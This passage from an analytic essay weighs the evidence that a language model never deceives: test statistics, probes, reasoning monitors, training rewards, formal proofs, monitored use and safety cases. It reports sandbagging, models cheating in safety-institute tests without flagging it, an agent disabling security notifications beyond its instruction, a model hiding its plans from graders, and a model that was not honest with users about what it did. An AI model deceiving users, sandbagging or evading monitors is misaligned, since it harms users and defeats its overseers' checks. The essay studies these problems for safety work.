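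Internal patterns can also persist after the behaviour they influence has changed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a copy of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and its share of misaligned replies to other questions rose from zero to 40.7%. Steering the copy with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which is well above the original model's score. The original's honesty direction therefore still worked in the copy, even though its honesty score was a poor guide to the copy's behaviour. The steered copy still gave misaligned replies more than 20% of the time, another sign that honesty and good behaviour in general are partly separate.

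More extensive training can also alter these patterns. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the chat models that developers make from them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. Chat training had apparently moved sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods, making a category that was fairly coherent in the base model less coherent in the chat model.

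New tools don't change the model, but they put it in situations the old tests did not cover. *Safety, or Just Capability?* gives a reason for caution. It reports that a model can rank near the top on AgentHarm, which tests whether models with tools carry out harmful tasks, and near the bottom on a measure of how well models judge records of other agents' work. This compares different models on different tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a tool. A developer could measure that effect by running the same requests with and without email access.

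Repeating an evaluation after each change is practical only for detecting large effects. About 300 new tests would probably reveal a rise in the deception rate to 1%, but detecting a rise to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests.

### When a classification changes what it classifies

The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a different doubt about stability. As Boyd presents his view, classifying people can change how they see themselves and behave, which changes how others classify them. A pupil whom teachers label a slow learner may stop trying and then fit the label better. Hacking concluded that such categories are not natural kinds, because their boundaries depend partly on how we classify people.

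Something similar could happen to language models even if they have no self-image. Developers train them on text that includes discussions of AI deception, and may also train them to pass tests based on a particular definition of deception.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 replies contain a false statement and another 20 mislead only by omission. A developer trains the model against a grader that detects false statements, and the number of replies containing them falls from 40 to 4. Deception as measured by the grader has fallen by 90%, but the total number of misleading replies has fallen only from 60 to 24, and the share that mislead only by omission has risen from 33% to 83%. Earlier findings about what this model's deception looks like or what triggers it may no longer apply, even if the model has not learned to hide anything.

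Classification might also make a category more coherent. If people write many stories in which villainous machines lie, seek power and despise humans, a model trained on them could learn to associate these traits. The persona directions that existed before fine-tuning fit this idea, as does the finding that the same insecure code had a different effect when it was course material. But neither result shows that the association came from stories about machines, and Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

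Boyd accepts that classification can strongly affect what people classify, but he replies that it does so only through ordinary causes, such as a teacher's decisions or a pupil's discouragement. The resulting similarities and differences are as real as any others, so a category that fits them can still support induction. He adds that today's classifications cannot change the past. Likewise, a new definition of deception may change how a developer counts the conversations it stored in September, but not what the model wrote in them.

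A critic could answer that the feedback is too strong and too obscure for anyone to predict what will happen next. Boyd thinks the burden of proof is on the critic. Economists, for example, can study how unemployment affects wages even though their theories and categories may influence the economy.

Boyd's reply refutes the claim that feedback makes induction impossible, but it does not show that any particular category will still support induction after the next round of training. Economists can rarely restructure an economy to remove whatever their statistics count as unemployment, whereas a developer can retrain a model against its own deception test within weeks. A test that the developer has never used in training is therefore better evidence about deception than one it has trained against.

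Developers have an advantage over people who study human society because they can repeat a model's training with one thing changed. They could train two copies of a small model on the same data, remove all discussion of AI deception from one copy's data, and compare which forms of deception occur together in each.

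## What can support the claim besides behavioural tests?

The developer's 10,000 clean tests raised the probability that its model never deceives only from 1% to 1.1%, when the only alternative was a model that deceives once in 100,000 uses. A different kind of evidence could raise it further. Suppose every honest model passes some new check, but only 10% of the deceptive ones do. If the developer's model passes, the odds that it never deceives rise tenfold, and the probability goes from 1.1% to 10%. The developer would need another 230,000 clean tests to get the same increase.

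Besides behavioural tests, a check could examine the model's internal activity, its written reasoning or its training. The value of each check depends on how often a deceptive model would pass it.

### Examining the model's internals

A model that deceives only after 100 replies gives the same answers in short tests as one that is always honest. But the two models must have different parameters, because otherwise they would also behave alike in long conversations. An auditor who found the mechanism that tracks the length of a conversation and changes the replies could discover the deception without a long conversation. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about models that are indistinguishable in tests doesn't rule this out, because it covers only evidence from behaviour.

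A clean audit supports a claim about untested uses only if deception in those uses would depend on something the audit can detect. To estimate how often an audit misses such a mechanism, researchers can train some models to deceive under a secret condition and count how many the auditors catch. If they catch 18 out of 20, the observed miss rate is 10%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. At a 28% miss rate, passing the audit would multiply the odds of honesty by about 3.5, compared with ten at a 10% miss rate, and would raise the developer's 1.1% probability of honesty to only 3.8%.

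This calculation also assumes that the auditors would be as good at finding deception that arose by accident in ordinary training as they are at finding deception that researchers planted. That is another inductive step, and current detectors often miss forms of deception that were not in their training examples. An audit that finds nothing is therefore still fairly weak evidence.

Developers have nevertheless begun to let outsiders examine their models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a November 2026 agreement under which researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will work inside OpenAI. They will mainly monitor training runs and find out what has gone wrong in them.

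### Reading the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to examine than internal activity. A model might write that the customer won't check, and then falsely say that a refund has gone through. Reasoning can reveal a deceptive tendency even when the model passes the test, for instance if it considers lying but decides it would get caught. To treat reasoning with no sign of deception as evidence of honesty, the developer has to assume that a deceptive model would at least sometimes write down what it was doing.

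Anthropic made a similar assumption when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities for signs of refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic thought a sandbagging model would probably mention it at least once, though it did not expect the model to do so every time.

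How strongly a lack of admissions in a model's transcripts counts against sandbagging depends on how often the model would admit to it. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain no admission of sandbagging, and the grader would have noticed one. The 95% upper bound on the rate of admissions is then 0.3%. If the model admits to half of its sandbagging, it sandbags in at most 0.6% of tests. If it admits to one case in 50, the bound is 15%, and if it never admits to any, the check gives no bound. Thezvi worries that the most dangerous models are exactly the ones that would not admit to sandbagging.

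A model could also hide information in the wording of its reasoning. Anthropic tested for this by training the model on paraphrased reasoning. Its performance didn't suffer, so the exact wording had apparently not mattered. But the test used problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, which give a model little reason to hide anything.

Recent results on cheating are discouraging. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's cybersecurity tests of five models, which cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as permitted. According to The Decoder, they also didn't flag it in their reasoning. AISI does not conclude that the models intended to deceive anyone. But if a model doesn't classify an act as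 cheating, its reasoning may contain no admission that a monitor could detect.

This kind of evidence may also become weaker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It therefore proposes requiring developers who want to exceed a first agreed level of capability to meet criteria centred on monitorability.

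Training can make the problem worse, because a model penalised by a grader for writing that it plans to lie may learn to keep lying without writing down the plan. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning.

### What the training rewarded

A developer can also argue from how the model was trained. The same training shaped its replies in the tests and in every later use, so a fact about that training could support an inference from the tests to later use, as Haüy's principle supported an inference from a few crystals to all the others. The fact usually proposed is that deception never earned the model a higher reward.

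Whether this is true depends on the graders used in training. Suppose a model has failed at a task. If it admits the failure, it earns nothing. If it claims success, it earns 1 when the grader believes the claim and loses L when the grader catches the lie. If the grader catches a share c of such lies, the average reward for lying is

(1 − c) − cL

If a grader catches 80% of lies, any penalty above 0.25 discourages lying. But if it catches only 10% of subtle lies, the penalty for those has to exceed 9. Training with a penalty of 1 would discourage crude lies and reward subtle ones. If the developer then uses the same grader in its evaluation, the evaluation will also miss most of the subtle lies.

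The model might deceive people even if deception never earned a reward. GPT-4o suggested violence after fine-tuning on insecure code, although nobody had rewarded it for suggesting violence. Training on safe replies also fits a "saferous" model as well as it fits a safe one. The argument from training therefore needs a further premise about how models extend what they learn to new situations.

### A safety theorem and its unproved premise

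Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to make an argument from training mathematically precise in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that models learn human drives by imitating human text, and that developers then reinforce goal-directed behaviour by rewarding replies for their effects on people. They propose a system called the Predictor, which only estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor can learn that people make a claim without treating it as true. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

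Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would cause that harm with more than a set probability, despite the guardrail. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible Predictors by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a million, the bound rises to one in 1,000.

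In the proof, the share of dangerous Predictors within each group after training is at most C × R by definition, and the average across groups can't exceed the highest group's share. How informative the theorem is therefore depends on the values of C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't prove it.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If serious harm required wrong answers to 30 particular questions, and a random Predictor had an independent 50% chance of getting each one wrong, about one Predictor in a billion would get all 30 wrong. However, the errors might have a common cause. In fine-tuned language models, a few internal directions seem to produce many kinds of misbehaviour at once, and a single mechanism could likewise produce all 30 errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor's hidden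 goal would either show up in its explanations or cause a pattern of errors that raises its training loss. That seems plausible, but it is a conjecture about what neural networks learn, and the proof does not establish it.

They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations. Researchers could look for such correlations by training many small Predictors, but they would then have to generalise the results to large ones.

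The theorem doesn't apply to the developer's model if the developer trained it on people's reactions to its replies. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labelling step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### What a formal proof can cover

A formal proof can establish a claim about every possible input without sampling. Suppose a program checks a model's replies and deletes every one that contains a certain account number. Anyone who can read the program can prove that no reply containing that number will reach a user, even if the model is deceptive or recognises every test.

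Proofs about neural networks themselves are harder, but they can work in a similar way. If an artificial neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a and b lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs, because 2a is at most 2 and b is at least 0. A verifier can carry such bounds from one layer of the network to the next. The bounds usually become looser, because the verifier may combine extremes that can't occur together. For example, if it doesn't track that two neurons both carry the same value x, which lies between 0 and 1, it computes bounds of −1 and 1 for their difference, although the difference is always 0.

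More exact methods avoid this but take far more computation. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The properties concerned which manoeuvre a network would recommend for a given range of distances, angles and speeds. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their inputs have no such simple ranges.

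A proof that a model doesn't deceive needs an exact specification of deception, and nobody has one. This is a bigger obstacle than computing power. A list of forbidden sentences wouldn't work, because "Your refund has gone through" is honest if the payment succeeded and may be deceptive if it failed. The specification would also have to define when a sentence in ordinary English is false. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, it would have to define what counts as the model's belief and intention too, which researchers can so far do only in small simulated games.

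Even a simple specification can miss what people care about. The program that deletes the account number would let through a reply that spelled the number out in words, so the secret would get out even though the proof was still correct.

A developer can prove a narrower and more useful claim, such as that no customer receives a message about a refund's status that contradicts the payment log. To do this, it could have ordinary software write every status message directly from the log and block all other messages on the subject. The proof assumes that the log is accurate and that the software recognises every message about refunds. Recognising them in free text may itself require a language model, which the developer would have to test.

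### Narrowing the claim

The developer can also narrow its claim to what its evidence already covers. It might say only that the model rarely deceives customers who ask about refunds in English, in sessions of at most 100 replies, with a particular system prompt. If software ends each session after the hundredth reply, the developer doesn't need evidence about how the model behaves in longer sessions.

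The claim is also easier to support if it covers fewer uses. If the shop plans only 300 conversations, and the tests represent them, even a model at the upper bound of 3 deceptions in 10,000 conversations has a 91% chance of deceiving no one in all 300.

Someone still has to enforce the limits of a narrow claim. If the shop starts using the assistant for sales negotiations because it did well on refunds, the evidence from refunds does not cover the new use. The developer also has to state the limits openly, because a customer who reads "tested for honesty" probably won't guess that the claim excludes conversations in French.

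### Evidence from monitored use

Monitoring a model after release closes the gap between tests and use, because the observed cases are real. It can also reveal failures that no tester thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had been through OpenAI's existing evaluations. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

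OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. An evaluator would have had to anticipate this misunderstanding to write a test for it.

Real use also provides a check on the tests. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests therefore made the models look worse than they were, whereas most people fear that tests make models look better. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would misbehave.

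Monitoring real use has the same statistical limit as testing. If the developer reviews the first 10,000 real conversations and finds no deception, the upper bound on the rate of deception in similar conversations is again 300 in a million. Applying this bound to later use assumes that the monitors catch deception and that later use will resemble earlier use. OpenAI acknowledges that both assumptions can fail, and adds that its internal use reflects the work of its own researchers. OpenAI also can't observe what the model would have done next when a safeguard blocks an action.

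Monitoring provides evidence of a failure only after it happens. By the time a monitor detects a lie about a refund, a customer may already have relied on it. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model to a few users first, provided that an early failure would be small. If a failure could be catastrophic, the developer cannot wait to observe it.

### When two sources share a flaw

Two pieces of evidence may add less than they seem to if they share a weakness, as when two graders miss the same lies. OpenAI tests models on fixed sets of tasks and on replays of real conversations, but it warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could therefore pass both.

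In the running example, suppose the developer uses two checks, a probe of the model's internals and a monitor of its reasoning. An honest model always passes both, and each check misses 10% of deceptive models. If the misses are independent, only 1% of deceptive models pass both, so passing both multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 100.

Now suppose the developer built both checks from examples of explicit lies, and 5% of deceptive models mislead people only by omission. Both checks miss all of these. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 10%, it must miss about 5.3% of the other models. If those misses are independent, the share of deceptive models that pass both checks is

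0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

Passing both checks then multiplies the odds by only 19.

| Evidence in addition to 10,000 clean tests | Factor by which it multiplies the odds | Probability that the model never deceives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1% |
| One check | 10 | 10% |
| Two independent checks | 100 | 53% |
| Two checks that both miss omissions | 19 | 17.5% |
| Any number of checks that all miss omissions | At most 20 | At most 18% |

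A third or tenth check with the same flaw would hardly help, but a third check independent of the first two would multiply the odds by another ten and raise the probability from 17.5% to 68%. The developer would therefore gain more from interviewing customers about what the model failed to tell them than from building a better detector of explicit lies.

The developer can look for a shared flaw by running both checks on models that researchers have made deceptive. Out of 100 such models, about one should pass both checks if the checks are independent, and about five if they share this flaw. But this test reveals the flaw only if some of the 100 models mislead by omission, so someone must already have thought of omissions.

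### Combining the evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Also in 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to hide its capabilities during evaluations or undermine monitoring, so developers could not simply trust good test results.

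In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research sets out four claims about subversion that it thinks developers must be able to make with confidence. Subversion means attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it. The claims depend on behavioural tests to different degrees.

| Claim | Main evidence | Role of behavioural tests |
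|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, graders and rewards | Small, though testing can show which acts a grader rewards |
| Evaluations suggest no tendency towards subversion | Evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion | They supply nearly all the evidence |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | Indirect, because tests show how much the monitors miss |
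| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Trials of the monitors | Large, because researchers need examples of such reasoning |

The claim about internal use is universal, but it covers a finite set of past events. The developer can check them all instead of generalising from a sample, but it needs monitors that miss very little.

If a safety case needs all four claims, the doubts about them add up. A developer who is 95% confident in each claim can be at least 80% confident that all four are true, whether or not the doubts are related. By contrast, the probe and the monitor both supported a single claim, and they were much more valuable if their errors were independent.

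In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of a frontier model that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of incidents:

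- People and AI agents should check the training data, and graders should penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.
- Developers should run alignment evaluations and worst-case stress tests, and set limits on evaluation awareness that block a run if a model exceeds them.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, monitor training as it happens, and keep records that nobody can alter.
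- Staff should write down how a run might go wrong, senior leaders should approve it, and the documentation should describe the remaining risks.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment of the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi calls the list a good one to aspire to but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusts the attempt to list every remaining risk.

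By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In the research stage, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on the models' alignment. The isolation depends on facts about the network, but OpenAI also tests it by having its strongest models try to break out. This is a behavioural test, so a model that hid its ability to escape would make the sandbox look safer than it was.

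As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The evidence for alignment comes mainly from evaluations, attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and observation of training and internal use. When the model meets the widest range of new situations, the assessment therefore depends most on how it will behave in them.

Behavioural tests can still be enough to stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed more deception than in GPT-6 Astra, including cases where the model was not honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI didn't need a theory of the model's internals to decide this, because a failed test counts against a model whatever caused the failure.

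Developers write their own safety cases, which gives them a motive to overlook weaknesses. thezvi describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing the four claims about subversion. They will have access to models, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers if a removal makes a conclusion harder to assess.
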